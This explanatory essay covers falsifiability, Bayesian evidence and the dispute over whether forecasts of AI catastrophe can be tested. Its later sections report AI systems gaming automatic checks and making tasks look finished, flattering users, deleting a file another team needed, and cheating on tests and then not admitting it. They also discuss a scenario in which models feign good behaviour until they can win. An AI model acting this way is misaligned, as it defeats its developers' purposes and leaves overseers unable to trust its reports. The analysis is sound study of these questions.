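Stanford inferred that today's scientists are probably overlooking serious rivals to their theories too. New evidence may separate our theories from those rivals, but by then there will be others. He concluded that we should use our best fundamental theories as tools without believing them. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, describes this as underdetermination combined with an older historical argument. The older argument is that scientists have so often given up theories they once held true that they will probably give up today's as well.

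Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith both replied in 2008 that Stanford's evidence is mainly about individuals. Darwin, Galton and Weismann each missed a possibility that other biologists found within a few decades, and the scientific community was much smaller then. Stanford answered that the range of serious possibilities seems to have no limit, so even a large community with plenty of time could not exhaust it.

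Ruhmkorff objects that this doesn't follow from the history. Being bad at noticing tigers doesn't mean there is always one nearby. The sample is also biased. Biologists eventually replaced all three theories, so each was certain to have a better rival, usually one that nobody had thought of at the time. A fair sample would also include theories with no serious unconceived rivals, but nobody can say which those are. This is a particular problem for Stanford's argument because it is so general. *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"* (2025) describes it as reasoning from all fields and periods to the science of the present and future.

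Norton adds that mature theories tend to survive within the range where scientists tested them. Newton's mechanics is still accurate enough for nearly every practical purpose, and fails only in conditions far from those that supported it, such as inside atoms or close to the speed of light. This also partly answers Salmon's worry. Any serious rival to a well-tested theory must fit the existing evidence, so it will probably make similar predictions about similar cases. We know much less about what it would predict in new conditions.

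These replies weaken Stanford's claim that there are always serious rivals we have missed, but they don't show that there are none. Ruhmkorff's later paper, *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019), accepts that people who believe our best theories owe some evidence that no plausible rivals remain, and argues that science may provide it in the long run. Dellsén suggests in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that scientists' failure to find a serious rival can be such evidence, but its strength depends on how the scientific community is organised and how long it has had the theory. Failed attempts over a century by scientists with strong incentives to find a rival are much better evidence than the absence of a rival a year after the theory is published.

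### When nothing happening is evidence

The same principle applies whenever people fail to find something. For any observation E:

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not-E) × P(not-E)

The probability we give H now is an average of the probabilities it would have after seeing E and after not seeing it. If seeing E would raise the probability of H, not seeing E has to lower it. An engineer who would treat a visible crack as evidence that a bridge is unsafe must therefore treat finding no crack as some evidence that it is safe.

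If we look for E and don't find it, how strongly that counts against the hypothesis depends on how strongly the hypothesis led us to expect E. Suppose an ultrasound scan finds 90 percent of serious cracks in a bridge, someone walking across notices 5 percent, and neither ever reports a crack that isn't there. If the scan finds nothing, the odds that the bridge has a serious crack fall to a tenth of what they were. If the walker notices nothing, they fall by only 5 percent. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is nearly right only when the search, like the walker's, would very probably have missed a crack that was there.

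Consider an event that is rare on one hypothesis and impossible on the other. Suppose two geologists disagree about a volcano that has not erupted in recorded history. On H1, it is dormant and has a 1 percent chance of erupting each year, whatever happened in earlier years. On H2, it is extinct and will never erupt. A quiet year has a probability of 0.99 under H1 and 1 under H2, so each quiet year multiplies the odds on H1 against H2 by 0.99. In the table, the two hypotheses start out equally probable.

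| Quiet years | Odds on H1 multiplied by | Probability that the volcano is dormant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.497 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.475 |
| 69 | 0.50 | 0.333 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.047 |

It takes about 69 quiet years to halve the odds. A single eruption would refute H2 outright.

The middle column also gives the chance of so long a silence if the volcano is dormant. So even if H1 is true, there is a 50 percent chance that the first 69 years will be quiet and the evidence will wrongly favour H2, though only weakly. Strongly misleading evidence is much rarer. A dormant volcano has about a 5 percent chance of staying quiet for 300 years, which would favour H2 by 20 to 1.

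Like "This bridge will fall one day", H1 is not falsifiable, but it gradually loses probability if nothing happens. The loss slows over time if the geologist who believes H1 is unsure of the rate. Suppose the geologist thinks the chance of an eruption is equally likely to be 10 percent, 1 percent or 0.1 percent a year. Sixty-nine quiet years still roughly halve the odds on "dormant". They also practically rule out the 10 percent rate, so the geologist's estimate of the chance of an eruption next year falls from 3.7 percent to 0.4 percent, and each further quiet year lowers the odds by less than the early ones did. A critic could fairly accuse the geologist of lowering the estimate to protect the hypothesis if the lower rates had appeared only after the volcano stayed quiet, but not if the geologist had stated all three rates at the start.

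### Expected evidence

To measure how quickly two hypotheses can be separated, it helps to take logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Good called the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the weight of evidence, and, as Costa notes, the weights of independent observations add up. Before observing anything, we can calculate the weight to expect if H1 is true by averaging over the possible outcomes:

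sum over outcomes of P(E|H1) × log[P(E|H1) / P(E|H2)]

Exchanging H1 and H2 throughout gives the expected weight in favour of H2 if H2 is true. Both quantities are zero if each outcome has the same probability under H1 as under H2, and both are positive otherwise. Testability against a rival is therefore symmetric, although the two quantities may differ when they are positive.

If the volcano is extinct, every year is quiet and adds a weight of log(1/0.99), or about 0.01 in natural logarithms. If it is dormant, the expected weight is infinite, because each year there is a 1 percent chance of an eruption, which H2 rules out. The infinity is misleading, since the average wait for that eruption is 100 years and until then the evidence favours H2. The figures are more useful if H2 is instead that the volcano is nearly extinct, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of erupting each year.

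| | If the volcano is dormant | If it is nearly extinct |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome that favours the truth | An eruption, by 100 to 1 | A quiet year, by 1.01 to 1 |
| Expected weight of evidence per year | 0.036 | 0.0095 |
| Years until the expected weight reaches 20 to 1 | 83 | 316 |

So evidence for the truth builds up almost four times as fast, on average, if the volcano is dormant. But that evidence comes all at once, with a 43 percent chance of taking more than 83 years, whereas the evidence comes in small, steady amounts if the volcano is nearly extinct.

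These rates apply only to watching for eruptions, and the geologists can run other tests. Suppose that 80 percent of dormant volcanoes of this type leak a certain gas, but only 10 percent of extinct ones do. If the geologists test for the gas and find none, the odds that the volcano is dormant fall to 0.2 / 0.9, or 22 percent, of what they were, which is as far as they would fall after 150 years without an eruption.

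## The dispute over whether forecasts of AI catastrophe are falsifiable

Critics of forecasts of AI catastrophe complain that these forecasts can't be tested in advance, because they describe a disaster but almost nothing that people should expect to see before it. Geologists, by contrast, can test whether a volcano is dormant or extinct without waiting for an eruption. They can check it for gas, because dormant and extinct volcanoes differ in more than how often they erupt.

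The best-known forecast of this kind comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. They argue that a superintelligence trained by anything like today's methods would have goals very different from ours and would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

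People in this dispute fall roughly into three groups. Pessimists such as Yudkowsky and Soares expect very capable AI and think it will probably cause a catastrophe. Optimists also expect very capable AI but think a catastrophe is unlikely. Sceptics doubt that anyone will build such AI soon. Whether the pessimists' forecast is testable depends largely on which of the other two groups' forecasts we compare it with.

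### The charge

A critic made the charge of unfalsifiability in 2023, in a discussion under the LessWrong post *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*. As the critic understood it, MIRI put the chance of catastrophe above 99 percent because of a deep insight into the nature of intelligence. The critic argued that anyone with such an insight should also be able to predict something definite and unusual about AI before the catastrophe. By the critic's analogy, if someone forecast that an asteroid would destroy the Earth, we would ask where in the sky to look for it before we moved into bunkers. The critic added that people who don't insist on such signs have historically ended up in cults.

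Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, made a similar complaint after MIRI (2024) announced that it was prioritizing policy and communications over technical research. He wrote that several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of catastrophe this century above 80 percent unless the world paused AI development, while he put it below 20 percent. He found their theories hard to test because they rarely made novel predictions about what would happen before a catastrophe. As far as he knew, events had not confirmed any of their major predictions in 20 years.

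In 2025 Barnett and colleagues applied the charge of unfalsifiability to the book. They argue that a theory about how training shapes an AI's goals should also apply to the systems that companies are already training. If it makes predictions only about superintelligence, they write, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an actual hostile superintelligence.

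They also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of fitting the theory to events afterwards. Neither man foresaw language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, or predicted that systems as capable as today's would be easy to make friendly. Yet both have maintained that their theory was compatible with these developments. Lakatos would have called a research programme with that record "degenerating".

The book's title is falsifiable in Popper's sense once someone adds a deadline. If a company builds superintelligence and people are still alive a century later, the claim that everyone dies within a century if anyone builds it is false. The charge that the theory is "functionally" unfalsifiable must therefore mean that nobody can make such an observation in time to use it.

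### Predicting the end but not the path

Yudkowsky answers that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the steps that lead to it. Barnett called this a cop-out, since forecasts usually get worse the further ahead they go. Other commenters on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, the announcement Barnett was answering, gave examples that supported Yudkowsky. You can be sure that the chess program Stockfish will beat you without being able to predict its moves. Chemists can often predict the final products of a reaction but not the unstable compounds that form along the way. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it will still be there after an hour is about one in a billion billion.

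Barnett accepted that such cases exist but did not think AI was one of them. Chemists have strong theoretical and experimental reasons to expect a particular final state. The chess analogy assumes that people and AIs will play a game only one side can win, that each side will act as a single player, and that the AIs will want to win. It also leaves open whether winning means killing everyone or just having more resources. Another participant pointed out that anyone who forecasts the climate of 2100 also has a forecast for 2040 and 2070.

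Even the radioactive atom allows an earlier test. Its half-life implies an even chance of decaying in each minute, so if it were still there after ten minutes, that would favour the hypothesis that it is stable by about 1,000 to 1. Moreover, physicists know the half-life because they have watched many similar atoms decay, and people trust Stockfish because it has won so many games, but nobody has watched a civilisation build superintelligence. The examples show that a theory can be right about an endpoint without predicting much about the path, but pessimists still need some other reason to believe in their endpoint.

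One participant suggested a reason of this type. Centuries before anyone had a working design, people guessed that human flight was possible because birds could fly. Similarly, human brains show that intelligence is physically possible, and nothing suggests that ours is the maximum. Barnett agreed that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but that claim is much weaker than the claim that it has an 80 percent chance of killing us this century.

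### What would have lowered their confidence

Someone else in the 2024 discussion noticed that people at MIRI seemed to have become more confident over the years. If events had made them more confident, then by Bayes' rule different events would have made them less confident, so their theory was testable all along.

One reply was that people can also change their minds by thinking, as when a mathematician works out whether a theorem is true without observing anything new. This is a fair answer, but pessimists who rely on it can't also cite the behaviour of AI systems as support.

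According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares present several cases of misbehaviour by AI systems as evidence of "alien drives" but give little weight to friendly behaviour, because companies trained the systems to seem friendly. Such uneven treatment can be reasonable within limits. Suppose the pessimists' theory implies a 20 percent chance that a certain test will catch an AI system deceiving its developers, and the optimists' theory implies a 2 percent chance. If the test catches the system, the result favours the pessimists by 10 to 1. If it doesn't, the result favours the optimists by 0.98 to 0.80, or about 1.2 to 1. Pessimists can therefore consistently treat one clean result as weak evidence, but they can't dismiss it entirely, since about eleven independent clean results would cancel out one failure.

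Some readers have a related complaint about Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes many different routes to catastrophe. They say that whenever critics rule out one route, another appears, so no amount of evidence could refute the forecast. But evidence can still count against a forecast that has many routes. If there are five independent routes, each with a 10 percent chance of leading to catastrophe, the overall chance is 41 percent. Ruling out one reduces it to 34 percent, and ruling out all five reduces it to zero. Engineers reason the same way about aeroplanes, which can fail in many ways. The complaint is fair only if the forecaster invents a new route each time someone rules out an old one, which is the kind of rescue Popper's rule forbids.

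### The dog in the burning room

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster whose views resemble MIRI's but are less extreme, answered the charge of unfalsifiability in 2023 by comparing pessimists to people who warn a dog that it is sitting in a burning room. They predict that the fire will grow, that the room will get hotter and brighter, and that the dog will eventually burn to death. The first two predictions can already be tested against the view that the fire will go out, but not against the view that it will grow just as fast and somehow leave the dog unharmed.

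Kokotajlo argued that pessimists likewise made many predictions that conflicted with what most people believed about AI. Most people thought nobody would build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) in our lifetimes. Others thought it would be a passive tool rather than an agent that pursues goals, or a collection of separate modules rather than a single system. But some optimists also predicted unified AI agents, and so far they have expected the same observations as the pessimists.

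The optimists and pessimists are in the same position as Engineers A and B in the bridge example. Suppose an onlooker initially gave the pessimists', optimists' and sceptics' views a probability of one third each, and that rapid progress in AI had a probability of 0.8 under the first two views and 0.1 under the sceptics'. After seeing rapid progress, the onlooker should raise the probability of the pessimists' view from 0.33 to 0.47. But the chance that very capable AI will be catastrophic, if it arrives, remains one half. Pessimists can take credit for being right about AI progress, but this does not support the part of their view that optimists reject.

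Some people had once denied both that such AI was coming and that it would be dangerous. Kokotajlo was frustrated that they now accepted that it was coming but called the rest of the forecast unfalsifiable. The 2023 critic replied that the early, correct claims were not specific to MIRI, since the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who was not a pessimist, had made them too.

Martin Randall, who joined the 2024 discussion to defend the ordinary meaning of "falsifiable", took the first post on MIRI's blog, from 2007, to imply that an AI could earn money, be charismatic, cure ageing and prove the Riemann hypothesis. He thought such predictions had aged very well but had never been falsifiable, because an AI without charisma would not show that no AI could be charismatic. They are existence claims in Popper's terms, but they were testable against the sceptics' view, because each success was much more probable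 if the sceptics were wrong.

Critics also accuse MIRI of making specific predictions that turned out false. For example, Yudkowsky once expected a small group to write an AI that would improve itself, and he gave little weight to neural networks or computing power. Kokotajlo thinks this criticism is overstated, since better algorithms account for about half of recent progress. The criticism is also hard to reconcile with the charge that MIRI's theory is unfalsifiable. Critics of creationism had the same difficulty when they called it both refuted and untestable. The two criticisms are compatible only if they apply to different versions of the theory. The older version described in some detail how superintelligence would arise, and those details have matched events poorly. The current version drops most of them, so there is less for observations to contradict.

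### Is falsifiability symmetric?

Kokotajlo concluded from the burning room that "falsifiability is symmetric". If pessimists and optimists make the same predictions, their views are equally unfalsifiable. By 2024 he was describing falsifiability as a relation between two theories and saying that nobody should call a single theory unfalsifiable, except as shorthand. He wrote that people who think two theories predict the same things but still prefer one should say that they found it more plausible to begin with.

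Randall objected with two theories about the Second Coming, one that Jesus will come again and the other that he will not. If he comes tomorrow, the second theory is shown to be false. If he doesn't, neither is, because he may still come later. So only the second theory is falsifiable, at least within any limited time.

Kokotajlo answered that anyone who expects the Second Coming must give it some small probability of happening tomorrow, while someone who doesn't expect it gives it almost none. Each day without it is therefore slight evidence against the theory that it will happen, just as each quiet year was slight evidence against the theory that the volcano was dormant.

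Randall's other example has three theories that start from the same elaborate premises. One predicts that the sky is green, another that it is not green, and the last that it could be either. By the usual definition, only the last is unfalsifiable. Randall argued that by Kokotajlo's definition, none is unfalsifiable compared with the others, because they make different predictions. Kokotajlo replied that we feel something is wrong with the last theory because we compare it with one that predicts a blue sky. If the last theory gives blue a probability of one half, a blue sky is twice as likely under the theory that predicts blue.

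But that answer assumes that the last theory assigns some probability to a blue sky. If its supporters say only that the sky could be any colour, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio between it and any other theory. Testability is still symmetric, because neither theory can be tested against the other, but the fault lies only with the one that gives no probability. Barnett raised this problem in part of his complaint, writing that MIRI's arguments were informal and relied on analogies, so it was hard to say exactly what they implied. Kokotajlo's point about symmetry does not answer this, although pessimists could fairly ask optimists to state their own probabilities too.

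Kokotajlo also argued that the usual definition of falsifiability excludes too much. Standard theories of cosmology allow a tiny chance that random particles will form a brain with any given set of experiences. No experience strictly contradicts such a theory, so by that definition it would be unfalsifiable. Randall answered that cosmologists assume they are not brains of this kind. In Duhem's terms, this is an auxiliary assumption, and with it the theories can conflict with observations.

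### Which sense each side uses

Randall and Kokotajlo were mostly arguing about what "falsifiable" means. Randall used the word in Popper's sense, and he preferred to call two theories that predict the same things "indistinguishable". Kokotajlo used it to mean testable against a rival.

Barnett framed his complaint in terms of falsifiability, but it was partly about how MIRI's predictions compare with rival ones. He asked for novel predictions, and Kokotajlo pointed out that the standard definition of falsifiability doesn't require novelty. Whether a prediction is novel depends on what other people already expect. So when Barnett says that MIRI makes no novel predictions, he means that it makes no predictions that he doesn't also make. If so, he also makes no predictions that MIRI would reject, at least about the years before a catastrophe.

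Barnett also told Kokotajlo that he would not call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had often made detailed forecasts for the next few years. The two hypotheses are similar, but Barnett thought their supporters differed in how willing they were to commit themselves in advance. Popper had likewise concluded that whether a theory is falsifiable in practice depends on how people defend it. Kokotajlo accepted willingness to commit as a good way to judge people. He wrote that fortune-tellers avoid any prediction their listeners don't already believe, while good forecasters look for disagreements and bet on them. He thought MIRI did better than the average intellectual by this standard but worse than some others who worry about AI.

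After the two men talked in person, Kokotajlo suggested a better way to state the problem. He wrote that the pessimists' theory and its optimistic rivals make the same predictions until it is basically too late. He considered this bad luck for humanity, not a reason to think the theory is false.

### Symmetric tests, uneven evidence

Even when two hypotheses can be tested against each other, the evidence for each may arrive in very different ways. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* criticises the practice of quoting a "P(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe, on the grounds that it is unclear what outcome would show the estimate to be wrong. In the essay's example, a forecaster who estimates 30 percent can say that a good outcome was the other 70 percent, and can claim to have foreseen a bad one.

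By itself, the pessimist's 30 percent estimate is compatible with both outcomes, but we can still test it against a rival estimate, such as an optimist's 1 percent. A catastrophe would favour the pessimist by 30 to 1, while a safe outcome would favour the optimist by 0.99 to 0.70, or about 1.4 to 1. But human extinction, unlike an eruption, would leave nobody to count the evidence, so the only outcome anyone could observe would favour the optimist, and only weakly.

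How much a quiet year counts against pessimists depends on how likely they thought a catastrophe was that year. The volcano had a 1 percent chance of erupting each year, but many pessimists think the danger is very low until AI becomes much more capable. If they put it at 1 in 1,000 a year for now, ten quiet years lower the odds on their view by only 1 percent. Critics are right that quiet years barely test such a forecast, but for the same reason, optimists get little support from AI not having killed everyone yet.

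### A fraud that pays its investors

Yudkowsky's *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (March 2024) attacked that last inference with a story about a financial fraud. A company run by Bernie Bankman has always paid its investors 144 percent of their money after two years. Its spokesperson says that the next investors will do equally well, and calls this a purely empirical prediction. An epistemologist, who speaks for Yudkowsky, replies that the payments have two possible explanations. Bankman may be investing the money brilliantly, or he may be using money from new investors to pay the old ones. Both explanations fit the payments so far, and both make claims that those payments alone don't establish.

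The spokesperson then asks whether the fraud will definitely collapse within two years. The epistemologist can't say, because such a scheme may last longer if enough new investors join. The spokesperson calls the fraud theory unfalsifiable, unlike the promise of 144 percent. The epistemologist replies that if a coin is fair, the first toss has an even chance of refuting the claim that it always lands heads, while no result can refute the claim that it is fair. Being easier to refute makes a claim easier to check but not more likely to be true, so it is no reason to believe that a coin you find in the street always lands heads.

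Popper would have agreed, since he thought that more falsifiable theories are less probable. But the payments are some evidence that the company is honest. If a fraud of this sort has an even chance of surviving another two years, every two years of payments doubles the odds of honesty. Someone who began by thinking fraud 1,000 times as probable as honesty, because hardly anyone earns 20 percent every year, should still think it 500 times as probable after the first two years. After ten years, the odds would still be about 31 to 1 in favour of fraud, because the investor's starting odds matter more than the company's record.

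Yudkowsky tells a similar story about AI. In it, early systems are too simple to consider harming us. Later ones reveal goals of their own, and companies train them not to. Still later ones understand what their developers want to see and behave well until they are sure they can win. If this is right, good behaviour by present systems is little evidence about superintelligence, because both pessimists and optimists expect it.

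Barnett and colleagues use a similar story to draw the opposite conclusion. A coworker brings homemade cookies to the office, which could be explained by generosity or by a plot to poison everyone. Without specific evidence of a plot, nobody should take the poisoning explanation seriously.

We judge the two stories differently because we already know that poisoners are extremely rare among colleagues who bake, while fraud is common among funds that promise steady returns of 20 percent. In both stories, people choose between explanations that fit the observations by asking how probable each one was beforehand. The disagreement is therefore about whether an AI that behaves well is more like the colleague or the fund, not about falsifiability. Investigators have exposed many frauds, but there is no record of past superintelligences to settle the question. One reader objected that far more AI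 experts doubt the pessimists than economists believe in schemes like Bankman's. An investor can ask to see the accounts, and the AI equivalent would be a way to find out what a system is trying to do without relying on how it behaves.

### Who has to prove what

In 2017 the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström coined the word "vulgopopperian" for people who misuse Popper to shift the burden of proof. Two colleagues in Gothenburg, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, had given a seminar against the idea that superintelligence might arrive within a century. Häggström compared the hypothesis that human technology cannot achieve superintelligence by 2100, except perhaps by extreme luck, with the hypothesis that it can if progress continues. He thought his colleagues treated the first like "All swans are white", accepting it until someone produced a counterexample, which here would be an actual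 superintelligence. In his view, they dismissed all other evidence as showing only a logical possibility.

Häggström imagined an opponent who makes the same mistake in the opposite direction. The opponent says that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be a reason, such as a mathematical proof that finding a workable design would take an impossibly long search. Until someone produces such a proof, the opponent argues, we should assume that superintelligence is within reach. Häggström thought the two positions were equally arbitrary. Popper's asymmetry concerns which observations could refute a hypothesis, not which hypothesis to believe while we wait for them.

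Dubhashi replied that he also ignored the chance that the particle accelerator at CERN would create a black hole and destroy the world. Häggström answered that physicists had published strong arguments that this chance was tiny, and that nobody had done the same for AI. A disaster that sounds improbable need not be treated as likely, but the claim that its probability is small also needs support.

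Policy decisions are different because governments need to justify what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. They consider three ways to justify such an estimate. Insurers use records of similar past events, but nothing similar to human extinction from AI has happened. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts, but AI researchers have no comparable theory. The third way is personal judgement, which they describe as a guess.

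They add that a good record of past forecasts does not solve the problem, because it reveals little about how well someone judges very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1 percent. If the two forecast different sets of events and we score them with a standard logarithmic rule, it takes about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first will get the better score. If both answer the same questions, luck affects them almost equally and the number falls to roughly 100,000, which is still far more than any forecaster will answer.

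Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the burden of evidence is "asymmetric" because pessimists use their estimates to call for restrictions on AI, and a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle concerns when coercion is justified, not which hypothesis is true, so applying it does not repeat the mistake Häggström described. But Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader pointed out that this is a confident claim about a risk they say nobody can estimate.

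Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends using probabilities for rare and unprecedented events, including in policy. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, takes the middle position that expert judgement may be the best evidence available, but policymakers can ask experts to express their uncertainty in ways other than a probability.

### When the decisive observation comes too late

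Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that by the time there is concrete evidence of a risk to humanity's existence, it may be too late to act. Since neither side can prove its case in time, the side that has to do so will lose the policy dispute, even if it is right. Optimists would get the policy they want if governments had to wait for proof of danger, and pessimists would if companies had to prove their AI safe first.

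Neyman and Pearson's approach to errors is more useful here, because it takes into account what each mistake would cost. In the simplest version, a precaution is worthwhile if

r × L > c

where L is the loss from a catastrophe, r is how much the precaution lowers the probability of one, and c is what the precaution costs. If a catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad as the cost of the precaution, it is enough to lower the probability by more than 1 in 10,000. Nobody has to show that a catastrophe is likely.

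However, pessimists can't win the argument just by making L enormous. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God. If L is practically infinite, the formula justifies any precaution with any chance of helping, whatever its drawbacks. The same reasoning would support opposite policies, since someone can always suggest how a restriction might cause a catastrophe instead of preventing one.

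The formula also shows why people can agree about the risk and disagree about what to do. When someone asked Barnett why a risk of just under 20 percent wasn't reason enough to stop AI research, he answered that a pause would barely reduce it. He expects the main dangers to develop gradually, long after people have handed most work to AI, and he doubts that researchers could solve those problems in advance. He also thinks a pause would do great harm, because most people alive today would die without the medical progress that AI could bring. In his view r is close to zero and c is large, so his opposition to a pause doesn't depend on whether the pessimists' theory is falsifiable.

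The size of r is as hard to measure as the risk itself, which is a reason to begin with cheap precautions that provide information. After scientists realised that an asteroid had probably killed the dinosaurs, governments paid astronomers to look for asteroids, and the astronomers found that the near-term danger was small. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly favour policies that would help across a range of possible risks and make governments quicker to respond to new evidence.

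For AI, the equivalent of the survey would be a test that separates pessimists from optimists while the systems are still too weak to do great harm. *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself* suggested that OpenAI publicly claim it could control its AI in some specific way. Both optimists and MIRI would have to regard the claim as a crux, so that nobody could deny or explain away a failure. Failure would be strong evidence against the optimists, but success would count against the pessimists only if they had predicted that the company would fail, and many of them expect companies to be able to control weak systems.

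## What the behaviour of present AI systems shows between rival accounts

Pessimists and optimists have not agreed on such a test, but they have argued over which of several named theories best explains one set of observations. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists six kinds of misbehaviour by AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the list looks just like what an "alien drives" theory predicts, and quite unlike what we should see if "it's easy to make AIs nice". Barnett and colleagues reply that a "human drives" theory fits every item better than the alien drives theory does.

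### Three accounts of the same misbehaviour

On the alien drives account, training gives an AI system a complicated mix of motives that nobody intended. These motives produce helpful behaviour in ordinary conditions but not in unusual ones. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to human evolution. Our ancestors' desires led them to pass on their genes, but the same desires stopped having that effect once people had birth control.

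On the easy-to-make-nice account, developers can make a system friendly with ordinary effort, and it will stay friendly in new conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this view to AI companies, but not everyone at those companies seems to hold it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for stronger safeguards in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), which begins with a section on "Intellect we don't fully understand". Barnett and colleagues don't quite hold it either. They argue that developers have made language models much more controllable by releasing them, finding problems and fixing them in the next version.

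On the human drives account, a system that has learned from human writing misbehaves in the ways people do. Barnett and colleagues think this matters because Yudkowsky and Soares favour making people more intelligent. They argue that if superintelligent humans would be acceptable, superintelligent AIs with similar morals would be too.

The three accounts conflict only in what they predict about a far more capable system. A system's tendency to flatter people could be both human-like and unintended, and a system with human faults could still be easy to correct. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect a far more capable system to have motives incompatible with our survival, while Barnett and colleagues expect its motives to stay within the human range, where developers can keep correcting them.

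### Cheating, flattery and hostile personas

The list includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 language model that often made hard programming tasks look finished without solving them. Developers train such models partly by rewarding work that passes an automatic check. If some checks are easier to fool than to satisfy, training will reward fooling them. With that auxiliary assumption, the alien drives account predicts cheating, because the system learns to pursue passing the check instead of the developer's purpose. The human drives account also predicts it, since people who are paid by results cheat too. Supporters of the easy account can explain the cheating by adding that developers had not yet tried hard to prevent it, but they then have to predict that it will become rare once developers do try.

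Similarly, all three accounts predict some flattery if developers train a system on users' approval and users enjoy praise. Yudkowsky and Soares make a more informative observation about a related problem: chatbots that encourage a user's delusions also explain, when asked in general terms, that doing so is harmful. So ignorance doesn't fully explain the behaviour, and it isn't enough for developers to teach a system what good behaviour is. But people also do things they would condemn in others, so this observation does not favour alien drives over human ones.

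The third kind of behaviour is adopting a hostile persona, as when the chatbot Grok began to talk like a Nazi. Barnett and colleagues point out that Nazis were human, and internet training data includes plenty of writing by such people. The episode is a sign of alien drives only if a persona reveals the model's underlying motives. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that assumption when the persona is friendly, arguing that a model playing a grizzled sea captain does not become one. They should discount hostile personas for the same reason. The episode still counts against the easy account if Grok's developer was trying to prevent such behaviour.

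Suppose these observations have the following probabilities under the three accounts. The numbers are invented, but they follow the reasoning above. The last row covers other oddities from the same page of the supplement, such as conversations between language models that turn into gibberish.

| Observation | Alien drives | Easy to make nice | Human drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems cheat on tasks | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
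| Systems flatter users | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| A system adopts a hostile persona | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Systems behave in ways no person would | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If the observations are independent, the first three together favour alien drives over the easy account by about 27 to 1, so Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the comparison they made. But the same three observations favour human drives over alien ones by 1.35 to 1. Adding the last row reverses this, favouring alien drives over human ones by about 5 to 1.

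Barnett and colleagues discuss only part of that last group. They accept that models act strangely when someone feeds them text designed to break their rules, but see no reason to think a superintelligence will face such inputs. That doesn't explain the strange behaviour that appears without an attacker. For example, a model playing Minecraft kept walling other players into a small box to protect them. A better reply would be that these are failures of understanding and reveal little about motives. The model was very bad at protecting people, but wanting to protect them is a very human drive. If so, all three accounts should give the last row about the same probability, and it can be left out of the comparison.

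A list of incidents is weak evidence. Suppose a chatbot does something alarming once in a million conversations and has 10 million conversations a day. The chance of a day without an incident is then about 1 in 22,000, so any account that allows such behaviour at all predicts that critics will be able to fill a list. The list also depends on who runs the tests. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that Anthropic's Claude models provide most of the laboratory examples because no other company was setting up the relevant tests. Rates are more informative than lists because the accounts disagree about how common misbehaviour should be and how readily developers can reduce it.

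### How often systems cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It uses 25 scenarios to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test counts three things as cheating: tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table shows the results for seven of the 20 models.

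| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and the rates vary widely even among Google DeepMind's own models. So frequent cheating is not an unavoidable result of the way companies now train AI. The easy account requires that developers can make cheating rare, and the low rates suggest that they can. The low rates count against any version of the alien drives account on which unwanted behaviour persists whatever developers do, but not against the version on which training removes the behaviour developers can measure and leaves the motives unchanged,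 since that version also predicts low scores. The high rates show that a model can be capable enough to sell and still cheat most of the time.

The scores also depend on the test. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

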